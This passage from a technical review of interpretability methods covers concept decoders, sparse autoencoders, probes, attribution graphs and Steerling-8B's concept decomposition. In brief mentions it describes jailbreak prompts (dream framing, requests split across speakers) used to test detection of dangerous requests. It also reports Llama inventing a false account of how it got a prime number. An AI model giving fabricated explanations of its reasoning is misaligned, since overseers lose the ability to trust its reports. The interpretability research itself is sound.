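Here, a is the activation vector from layer 15, with 4,096 entries. The encoder matrix E scores 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and W turns them back into a vector of the original width. A second copy of Llama, the decoder, receives these vectors in place of ordinary token inputs, followed by a question. The decoder has no access to the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its selection of concepts can't be tailored to the question.

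Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers divide web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama processes the first 32, and the encoder converts its activations at the last 16 of those into sparse codes. The decoder has to predict the remaining 16 tokens from these codes. It receives at most 256 active concepts per passage, compared with 65,536 numbers in the original activations. The researchers train the encoder together with a small set of weights added to the decoder.

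In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. The researchers held out questions about gender and age for testing.

As in a TopK SAE, many concepts stop activating during training. Nearly a third died in a run of 72 million tokens. The researchers therefore added an auxiliary loss for concepts that had not activated within the last million tokens. For each activation vector, it selects the 500 such concepts with the highest dot products and moves their encoder directions slightly towards the vector:

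auxiliary loss = −(ε/500) × (sum of eᵢ · a over the 500 selected concepts)

Here eᵢ is a concept's encoder direction and ε is 0.0001. Minimizing this loss raises the concepts' scores on similar vectors until some of the concepts enter the top 16. The loss kept more than 90% of concepts active. Gao and colleagues instead train dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. Their method does not apply directly here because this system does not reconstruct the vector, and adapting it would have required running the decoder twice as often.

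The researchers chose k = 16 after finding that training with larger values brought little or no improvement. Ordinary SAEs trained on the same text gained much more when k rose from 16 to 50, possibly because an SAE has to reproduce everything in the vector, whereas this encoder only has to pass on what helps predict the following text.

### When 16 concepts are enough

The main baseline was LatentQA, which uses the same kind of decoder but feeds it the full activation vectors. On the held-out questions about gender and age, the sparse system did worse than LatentQA early in training and about as well from 36 million tokens onwards. A version that used a fixed SAE as its encoder did poorly, apparently because the 16 concepts that best reconstruct a vector differ from the 16 most useful for answering these questions.

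Harder tests showed that some information was lost. In one, the researchers used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. When the prompts presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognized the dangerous request in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. When the prompts split the request between three speakers, the same decoder succeeded more than three times as often if it was given the full activation vectors, so the vectors contained usable information that was missing from the top 16 concepts.

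Some of that information was just below the cut-off. Raising k from 16 to 32 at test time, without retraining, helped the decoder recognize dangerous requests. Raising it to 64 sometimes made the results worse, probably because the decoder had never been trained on so many concepts at once, so a drop in performance at higher k does not show that the extra concepts are noise.

In another test, a user asked Llama for a large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the number, Llama often made up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut most often when it received the full vectors, and LatentQA did so nearly as often. When limited to 16 concepts, the decoder began to succeed only after 72 million tokens of training. Better selection of concepts can therefore recover some of the information lost by keeping so few.

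LatentQA is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effect of the limit, because its decoder also learned differently. On the dangerous requests, the decoder trained on sparse codes did much better than LatentQA even when both received full vectors. Huang, Choi and colleagues suggest that training with the limit made the decoder more sensitive to finer details.

A decoder may also find information that a person reading the concept descriptions would miss. In one example, the prompt implied that the user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant active concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can learn that such concepts tend to indicate men, but they look like mistakes to a human reader.

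### Zeroing the inactive latents

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested directly whether latents that fail a cut-off matter to a probe. They studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, as it learned one set of classes and then another. For the first set, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on the classifier's activation vectors and sorted its latents as follows:

1. Average the latent's activation over all training images.
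2. Count the images on which its activation exceeds that average.
3. Call the latent active if these make up at least 5% of the images, and inactive otherwise.

This rule gives one list of active latents for the whole dataset, whereas TopK and JumpReLU select latents separately for each vector. A latent that is very strong on 4% of images therefore counts as inactive everywhere. The rule is strict for one of the datasets, which had 20 classes per task. If the classes are equally common, each makes up 5% of the images, so a latent that responds to only one class fails the test if it misses even one image of that class.

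The researchers then set the inactive latents to zero and measured how well probes could still identify the image's class. They did not simply replace the activation vector x with the SAE's reconstruction, because that would also remove the reconstruction error. Their SAEs explained somewhat more than 60% of the variance, so the error could be large. Instead, they decoded the code twice, with and without the inactive latents, and applied only the difference:

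x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

Here f is the original code, f′ is f with the inactive latents set to zero, and D is the decoder matrix. The reconstruction error is the same in x and x′, so any loss of accuracy comes from the zeroed latents.

In the earlier "Canada" example, the vector was (2.6, 0.8, 0.3), and the code contained "country" and "North America" but not "starts with C". If we zero "North America", whose contribution is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the corrected method gives (2, 0, 0.3), while decoding only the remaining latent gives (2, 0, 0). A probe for "starts with C" that reads the third entry would still work in the first case but fail in the second, even though we zeroed only "North America".

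The probes kept most of their accuracy in all the settings tested, which covered two datasets and four training methods. However, a probe on x′ can still use the reconstruction error, as the probe for "starts with C" does. Its accuracy shows that the inactive latents are not needed when everything else remains, but not that the active latents are sufficient. Filus and colleagues also tested probes that read SAE latents instead of the vector. These probes cannot use the error directly, and they also kept most of their accuracy.

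Varying the 5% limit from 0.6% to 20% made little difference. Accuracy dropped slightly more at limits below 5%, although a lower limit zeroes fewer latents. The researchers suggest that a low limit keeps latents that are less relevant, but this does not explain why zeroing fewer latents would reduce accuracy more, and the difference may be due to chance.

### Inactive latents after further training

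*Lost or Hidden?* mainly examined whether a classifier that forgets a task also loses the concepts behind it. With ordinary training on the image dataset CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first five classes fell from 93% to 67% after the classifier learned five more. Many latents that had been active on the first five classes no longer passed the 5% rule.

Filus and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the new activation vectors back to the old ones. Applying the map before the SAE's encoder reactivated many of these latents and restored most of the lost probe accuracy. The information was still in the vector, but the directions had shifted, so the encoder no longer detected it. An analyst who looked only at the active latents would have concluded that the concepts were gone.

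The researchers also trained classifiers to predict, from the new vectors, which images each missing latent had originally been active on. They counted a latent as lost if the map did not reactivate it and its classifier had an F1 score of zero, and they found none. This is a weak test, since random guessing also scores above zero. For a latent active on 10% of images, labelling a random half of the images as active gives an F1 of about 0.17. One latent that counted as decodable scored only 0.28.

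### Information the model may not use

A probe learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, which may have little to do with the intended concept. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. This result therefore does not show that Gemma represents whether a person or an AI wrote a text, let alone that it uses this information.

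Even partly random dictionaries can support good probes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. At an L0 of 225, the best single latent for each task had an average accuracy of about 70%, both in a normal SAE and in one with random decoder directions. With random encoder directions, the average was 65%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. These dictionaries had 73,728 latents, so some will match almost any label by chance. Probe accuracy can therefore show that a code preserves information, but not that its latents match the model's concepts.

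The concept decoder raises the same problem. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. Huang, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish why Llama refused.

The evidence is stronger for another of Llama's errors, ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons that respond to dates, which is evidence that Llama uses the date information when it compares the numbers. The decoder's answers alone could not show this.

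A failed readout is also hard to interpret. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the full representation of a particle physics model predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the tests for this quantity. The information may be missing from the code or spread over several latents.

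### Questions outside the test suite

A set of tasks can reveal only the losses that affect those tasks. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Tests on English texts alone would have missed this problem. The SAE probe also did worse on average than logistic regression on the full vector across eight tasks with changed test data, such as translated texts or altered names.

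An average over many tasks can hide the loss of a concept even when one of the tasks tests for it. Suppose a stricter threshold makes one task impossible, so that its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and leaves the other 112 unchanged. The average over all 113 tasks falls by only 0.0044. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much the average varies when repeating the same test on the same SAE. For probes with five latents, two single runs have to differ by about 0.008 before the difference is reliable. Losing one concept completely would therefore change the average too little to detect, though the loss would be obvious in the results for that task.

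## Keeping concepts by their effect on the output: attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates how much each active concept contributed to a particular output and keeps the largest contributors, so it can keep a weakly active concept and drop a strongly active one. A probe, by contrast, measures what someone could learn from a code, whether or not the model uses it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to study how an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produce single tokens.

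### A model rebuilt from latents

SAE latents describe an activation vector but not the computation that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder to describe that computation. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse code, in which JumpReLU thresholds determine which latents are active. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the main activation vector at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

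The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 are active at each token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active at each token and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

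Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the rebuilt model for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back as constants. They also freeze the normalization factors and the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) at their values in the original model. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each latent's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

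### From active latents to a pruned graph

The method builds and prunes the graph in six steps:

1. **Nodes:** Each latent active at a token becomes a node, so a latent active at three tokens has three nodes. The prompt's tokens and the likely output tokens also get nodes, as does the reconstruction error at each layer and token.
2. **Edges:** The edge from node s to node t is aₛ × w. Here aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the amount that one unit of s adds to the pre-activation of t without passing through other latents.
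3. **Shares:** The program takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node. Each node's incoming shares then add up to 1, and suppressing a latent counts as influence just as exciting it does.
4. **Influence:** The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If M is the table of shares, the strengths of all paths between all pairs of nodes are M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output, averaged over output tokens according to their probabilities.
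5. **Node pruning:** The program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to 80% of the total.
6. **Edge pruning:** It recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and multiplies each by the influence of the node it leads to. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total.

Here is an invented example for the prompt "The capital of Canada is". The graph has "Ottawa" as its only output and leaves out the nodes for the prompt's tokens. Three latents are active: "Canada" at 0.5, "encyclopedia style" at 5.0 and "say Ottawa" at 2.0. One unit of "Canada" adds 3 to the pre-activation of "say Ottawa", so that edge is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. One unit of "encyclopedia style" adds only 0.02, so its edge is 5.0 × 0.02 = 0.1. An error node contributes the other 0.4 of the pre-activation of "say Ottawa", which is 2.0. The output receives 3.2 from "say Ottawa", 0.2 from "encyclopedia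 style" and 0.6 from the error node.

| Node | Activation | Share of input to "say Ottawa" | Share of input to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say Ottawa | 2.0 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Canada | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| error node | – | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| encyclopedia style | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

"Canada" has no direct edge to the output, so all its influence passes through "say Ottawa" and equals 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The four influences add up to 1.80. "Say Ottawa" and "Canada" make up 78% of that, and including the error node would raise the share to 95%, so the 80% cut-off removes the error node and "encyclopedia style". Selecting the two most active latents instead would have kept "encyclopedia style" and lost "Canada".

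Activation still matters, because the strength of each edge is proportional to the activation of its source. A latent with low activation is kept only if large weights make up for it.

### How much the pruning removes

With these cut-offs, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the cut-offs arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

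Two scores measure how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through latents. In the example it is 0.69, if "Canada" and "encyclopedia style" get all their input from tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging, across nodes, the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning lowers the example's replacement score to 0.60.

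The 80% cut-off does not mean that the graph explains 80% of the output, since a path adds to the influence of every node along it. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these results:

| Node cut-off | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the cut-off from 95% to 80% removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Each of these nodes contributes little, but together they account for a sizeable part of the explanation.

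Later work keeps much of this procedure. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same 80% and 98% thresholds, but first limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential latent nodes because larger graphs do not fit well in memory. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images, and traces what activated a chosen latent. Before pruning, the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to that latent's pre-activation, so the shortfall after pruning shows how much was removed.

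### Influence compared with activation strength

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts a latent's effect on the output better than activation strength does. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the output, and activation strength predicted it worst.

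They also compared the influence of one latent on another with the effect of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement is less certain across many layers. When they disturbed the rebuilt model and the original in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, compared the two ways of selecting latents directly. They ran models on a fixed number of latent nodes per prompt and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's. Their effect score for a latent at one token is

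(a − a′) × (decoder direction · gradient), summed over the places the latent writes to

Here a is the activation on the prompt, a′ is the activation on an altered version of it, and the gradient is the output's sensitivity to changes at that place. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and the other was to complete the documentation of a piece of code. The table gives the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions match.

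| Task and model | 50 most active | 50 by effect | 200 most active | 200 by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.85 |
| Names, Gemma 2 2B | 1.29 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Documentation, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Documentation, Gemma 2 2B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Selecting by effect did better every time, and its advantage grew with the number of latents kept. Part of that advantage may come from the altered prompt, which only the effect score uses. A latent that is equally active on both versions of the prompt gets an effect score of zero, however much the model uses it.

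Chen and colleagues also found that it took about 4,000 randomly chosen active latents to match 100 selected by effect. On the names task, though, the 200 latents with the largest effects recovered only 43% of Llama's preference for the correct name and 55% of Gemma's, so the rest still mattered as a group. The paper's conclusion that most active latents are causally irrelevant is therefore too strong.

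Removing latents one at a time can miss this. In the same study, only about 185 latents in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when removed alone, because others compensated. Chen and colleagues therefore gave a bonus to latents just below the cut-off whose effect was larger in combination with latents already kept. One latent kept because of the bonus in Llama detects tokens that start with "J". It and a latent for given names had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. With the bonus, 50 latents did about as well on the names task as 75 without it.

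### Error nodes

An error node carries the part of an MLP's output that the active latents fail to reproduce. It influences later nodes but has no inputs, so tracing a path backward stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph does not show what activated the latents related to refusal.

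Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tried to reduce this error by changing how the transcoder selects its latents. Their rule sets one budget for the whole model at each token, 360 latents across 36 layers, and lets the layers compete for it. It ranks latents by activation times the length of everything they write to later layers. This measures the size of a contribution, though not its effect on the output. They compared four rules on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts:

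| Rule | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 latents in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The new rule moved latents from the last layers to the middle ones, which are harder to reconstruct, but about 38% of the influence on the output still started at error nodes. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths for influence. BatchTopK was trained with 360 latents per token but kept only 289 after training because its thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents.

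### How much of the error is predictable

If the error came only from concepts missing from the dictionary, a larger dictionary should remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the original activation vector to the SAE's error. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, and around half in many cases. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear function usually explained 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly at the same tokens as smaller ones.

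Concepts that have their own directions but are missing from the dictionary should show up in the linear part of the error, and this part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of Gemma, the remaining nonlinear part stayed about the same when the number of latents increased more than tenfold at a fixed L0, but it fell when L0 rose, which let more latents be active.

The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, it improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. But the nonlinear part is harder to describe with latents. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and the latents for the nonlinear part were somewhat less interpretable. Searching for a better set of active latents at the same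 L0 reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, suggest that curvature explains some of the remaining error. If activation vectors lie on a curved surface, a few straight directions can closely match only a small area of it. They studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two models, using the kind of scaling law that Gao and colleagues had fitted for GPT-4. The law's second term, B, is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. They could estimate B for only six layers, because the others had too few dictionary sizes. Among those six, the layers with more strongly curved activations had a higher B within each model.

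They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, where they could vary curvature separately from the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature best predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in a real model with an unlimited dictionary. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that a constant such as B in a fitted formula is extrapolated, so it does not prove that the error is irreducible. A larger dictionary can also place more directions along a curve. Shi and colleagues add that researchers use "dark matter" for two different quantities, unexplained variance and the influence of error nodes in a graph.

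Enlarging a transcoder's dictionary reduces its error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents lowered their transcoder's unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it by about 9%. If the 11% trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many latents.

Some of the damage is easier to repair. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage to ordinary SAE training, in which the SAE also learns to preserve the model's predictions. This reduced the reconstruction's harm to those predictions by 20% to 50%. A correction limited to two directions gave more than half of the improvement, which suggests a simple common cause. Karvonen expects the extra training to reduce the influence of error nodes too, although these experiments used SAEs, not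 transcoders.

### Concepts that vanish without an error

An error node shows that something is missing, but a concept can also disappear from the code when the error is zero, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They analyse an SAE that has no constants and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and they assume that concepts sharing dimensions point away from one another, as in the toy models of superposition. They prove that, under these conditions, an SAE with the lowest possible error can still score each concept by its dot product with the vector and set negative scores to zero.

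Suppose three concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation vector is then (0.5, 0.2), and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The code gives the strongest concept a lower value than the first, and gives the third a value of 0. It still reconstructs the vector exactly, so a graph built on it would have no error node here and would not show that the third concept had cancelled most of the second.

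In another of their examples, three directions lie 120° apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The code is (0.3, 0, 0), which omits both weaker concepts, and the squared error is a quarter of the vector's squared length. A better encoder could produce (0.4, 0.2, 0), which rebuilds the vector exactly. But no encoder could recover all three strengths from this vector alone, because equal amounts of the three concepts cancel out.

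Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where concepts are so rare that almost no vector contains more than one. Real activation vectors seem to contain many. It is less clear how often a model's concepts oppose each other as neatly as in these examples.

### What never becomes a node

Only latents that passed the transcoder's own threshold can be ranked by influence. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building attribution graphs, computes the effects of non-zero latents, error nodes and input tokens. A latent just below its threshold is zero, so it has no node, and whatever it would have contributed becomes part of the error.

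An activation threshold can remove the most important concept from a graph because it takes no account of the concept's effect on the output. If the threshold for "Canada", the most important concept in the earlier example, were 0.6, its activation of 0.5 would become zero, and the edge from "Canada" to "say Ottawa" would come from the error node instead. The error node's influence would rise from 0.31 to 0.91, and the replacement score would fall from 0.69 to 0.09.

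A latent can also matter because something switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which latents for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the attribution graph shows only active latents. They found the inactive ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when someone already has a suitable comparison in mind, but there are millions of other inactive latents to consider.

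Even an active latent can have more effect than the graph shows, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and so leaves out any effect the latent has by changing them. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected which tokens the attention heads attended to.

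*ADAG* (2026) avoids the transcoder's threshold by building graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder's latents. It keeps the neurons whose contribution exceeds a set fraction of the target. The model's forward computation stays intact, so there is no reconstruction error and the graph needs no error nodes. Single neurons are harder to interpret than latents, but *ADAG* groups neurons that play similar roles in the graph and has a language model describe each group.

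## A language model built on concept activations: Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, built concepts into its language model Steerling-8B and trained the two together. Researchers fit SAEs and transcoders, by contrast, to a finished model that never had to use the concepts these methods find. Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters and scores 134,928 concepts at every token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

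Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in, beginning with the ones it predicts most confidently rather than going from left to right. It is trained to restore randomly masked tokens.

Steerling-8B uses a variant of the concept bottleneck, a 2020 design for classifiers. A bottleneck classifier first scores a list of named concepts, such as "has wings", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A person can see which concepts led to the label and change a score to test its effect. No fixed list of names covers everything in ordinary text, so Steerling-8B adds unnamed concepts and a remainder.

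### Splitting the activation vector

After its last layer, Steerling-8B holds an activation vector h with 4,096 entries for each token. An ordinary model would compute the scores of all possible output tokens directly from h. Steerling-8B first rewrites the vector as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ covers 33,732 known concepts, which have names and labelled examples. Each has a learned direction Kᵢ, called its embedding, and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. k̂ is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ. û is a similar sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. Training fits them to what is left of h after subtracting the known concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets each discovered concept by looking at the words its embedding favours most. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, corresponds to an SAE's reconstruction error.

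The score of an output token y is the dot product of h̄ with a vector W for that token, so it splits into separate contributions:

score of y = k₁(K₁ · W) + k₂(K₂ · W) + … + û · W + ε · W

The û term splits further into one contribution per discovered concept. Here is an invented example for the output "Ottawa", with only four known concepts:

| Part | Activation | Embedding · W | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
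| Canadian geography | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| capital cities | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| encyclopedic tone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| government buildings | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| all discovered concepts | – | – | 0.80 |
| residual | – | – | 0.41 |
| Total | – | – | 5.50 |

The contributions always add up exactly because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss. This makes h̄ equal to h, so the finished model makes the same predictions as it would without the split. The exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are right, since random embeddings would also produce one, with a different residual.

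Training still encourages the model to use its concepts, because it randomly sets parts of the residual to zero. The rate was 10% in the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% in mid-training, a further run of 150 billion tokens. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a stricter early design that passed only k̂ + û to the output.

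### How many concepts enter the sum

The paper's main equations sum over all concepts. The activations come from a sigmoid, a function whose output is always greater than 0 and less than 1. Every output score would therefore have 134,928 concept terms, most of them tiny.

Guide Labs' software package *Steerling* describes the known part as a weighted sum of the top k embeddings. Madsen and colleagues report that, from mid-training onwards, the model keeps only the 32 known and 128 discovered concepts with the highest scores, so at most 160 contribute to any output score. These values should apply to the base model that Guide Labs released, since it had been through mid-training. The settings for the main run are unclear because one of the paper's tables gives a k of 16 for known concepts and another describes both sums as dense.

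If we keep only the top three known concepts in the "Ottawa" example, we drop "government buildings". Its contribution of 0.30 moves to the residual, which rises to 0.71. The total stays at 5.50, so the cut changes the explanation but not the prediction. The model ranks concepts by activation, so the cut keeps "encyclopedic tone" even though it contributes less than "government buildings".

The cut saves little computation. The table gives approximate multiplications per token, in millions, calculated from the sizes of the matrices:

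| Step | All concepts | Top 32 and top 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the known concepts | 138 | 138 |
| Adding up their embeddings | 138 | 0.1 |
| Scoring the discovered concepts | 27 | 27 |
| Adding up their embeddings | 27 | 1 |
| Total | 330 | 166 |

As with SAEs, the scoring step remains, so the cut removes only about half of the work. This saves about 2% of the roughly 8 billion multiplications that an 8-billion-parameter model does per token. The actual saving may be smaller, because Madsen and colleagues' formula for computation still includes the full sum over known concepts.

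The savings are much larger when the activations are stored. At 16 bits each, all 134,928 activations take about 270 kB per token, while keeping 160 of them with 32-bit indices takes 960 bytes.

Guide Labs stores the embeddings of the discovered concepts as a product of two smaller matrices, which reduces the numbers stored from 414 million to 27 million. As a result, all 101,196 embeddings lie in a 256-dimensional space, and û cannot reproduce anything outside it. In a test on models with 1.5 billion parameters, this factorization lowered the share of the output that ran through concepts from about 0.90 to 0.80.

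Madsen and colleagues argue that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own embedding. But 134,928 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space must overlap, and those of the discovered concepts are far more crowded. Different combinations of concepts can therefore produce nearly the same vector, and the model's activations are only one way to describe that vector.

### Labelling 11 billion chunks

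The known concepts need labelled text, and Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce it. Atlas works on chunks, which are runs of whole sentences of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. It has three stages:

1. A language model gave free-form tags to 44 million chunks, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics. Guide Labs added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to AI alignment.
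3. A smaller model, the annotator, learned from 2.3 million of the chunks to score any text for all the labels.

Guide Labs then ran the annotator on about 11 billion chunks, containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Topics, tone, demographic references and alignment categories each have their own score threshold and cap on the number of labels per chunk. Madsen and colleagues do not give the values. A concept can go unlabeled because its score is too low or because too many others in its group scored higher.

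The training data contain only the IDs of the concepts that passed, not their scores. Storing every score at 16 bits would take about 740 TB. In a test on 597,000 chunks, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk, and at that rate the IDs for the whole corpus take about 0.4 TB. Guide Labs also kept a 1,024-number summary of each chunk so it could recompute the discarded scores.

The loss of weak scores matters more here than in an ordinary database, because the labels determine what the model learns. For each chunk and concept, the training loss is

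−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

where P is the model's estimate that the concept is present, and y is 1 if the ID was stored and 0 otherwise. A concept that just missed the threshold gets the same zero as one with no connection to the text, so training pushes the model's score for it down. When Guide Labs trained the annotator, by contrast, it treated missing labels as unknown.

The labels that passed also vary in how well they fit their chunks. A language model rated the fit from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection, and the average was 2.94. Human ratings in related tests were about 0.4 points higher.

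### From token scores to a chunk score

A label applies to a whole chunk, but the model scores concepts at individual tokens. To compare the two, training combines the token scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on into one probability:

P = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

P is the chance that the concept occurs at least once, if each score is a probability and the tokens are independent. If a concept scores 0.01 at each of 150 tokens, then P = 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.78. If we first set every score below 0.05 to zero, P is zero. Taking the highest of the original scores instead would give 0.01.

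The 0.78 may be too high, since all 150 scores can be wrong together if the model misidentifies the subject of the passage. Steerling-8B also applies the rule only to masked tokens, since those are the ones it learns to predict. If half of the 150 tokens were masked, the result would be 0.53. The known concepts at the masked positions partly describe words that the model has not yet filled in.

Because small scores add up, the model has to keep the scores of absent concepts extremely low. For P to be 1% over 150 tokens, the average score must be about 0.00007. A score of 0.01 looks negligible, but it is more than 100 times that average, so in a well-trained model it would be evidence for the concept.

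The rule also favours tokens that already score highly. The slope of the loss gives the strength of the push on each token's score before the sigmoid:

- s(1 − P)/P upwards if the chunk has the label
- s downwards if it does not

A token at 0.5 therefore gets 50 times the upward push of a token at 0.01 in the same chunk. This push fades as P approaches 1, so once a few tokens clearly indicate the concept, training does little to raise the other tokens' values.

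A concept can count as present in a chunk without entering any output sum. If 32 other concepts score higher at every token, the top-k cut removes it each time, but the presence rule, as Madsen and colleagues write it, still uses its full scores. The cut also affects explanations of longer outputs, which add up each concept's contributions over a chunk. If a concept's embedding contributes 2 at full activation, then before the cut, 150 activations of 0.01 add 3.0, more than the 1.8 from a single activation of 0.9. The cut may remove all 150 of those small contributions.

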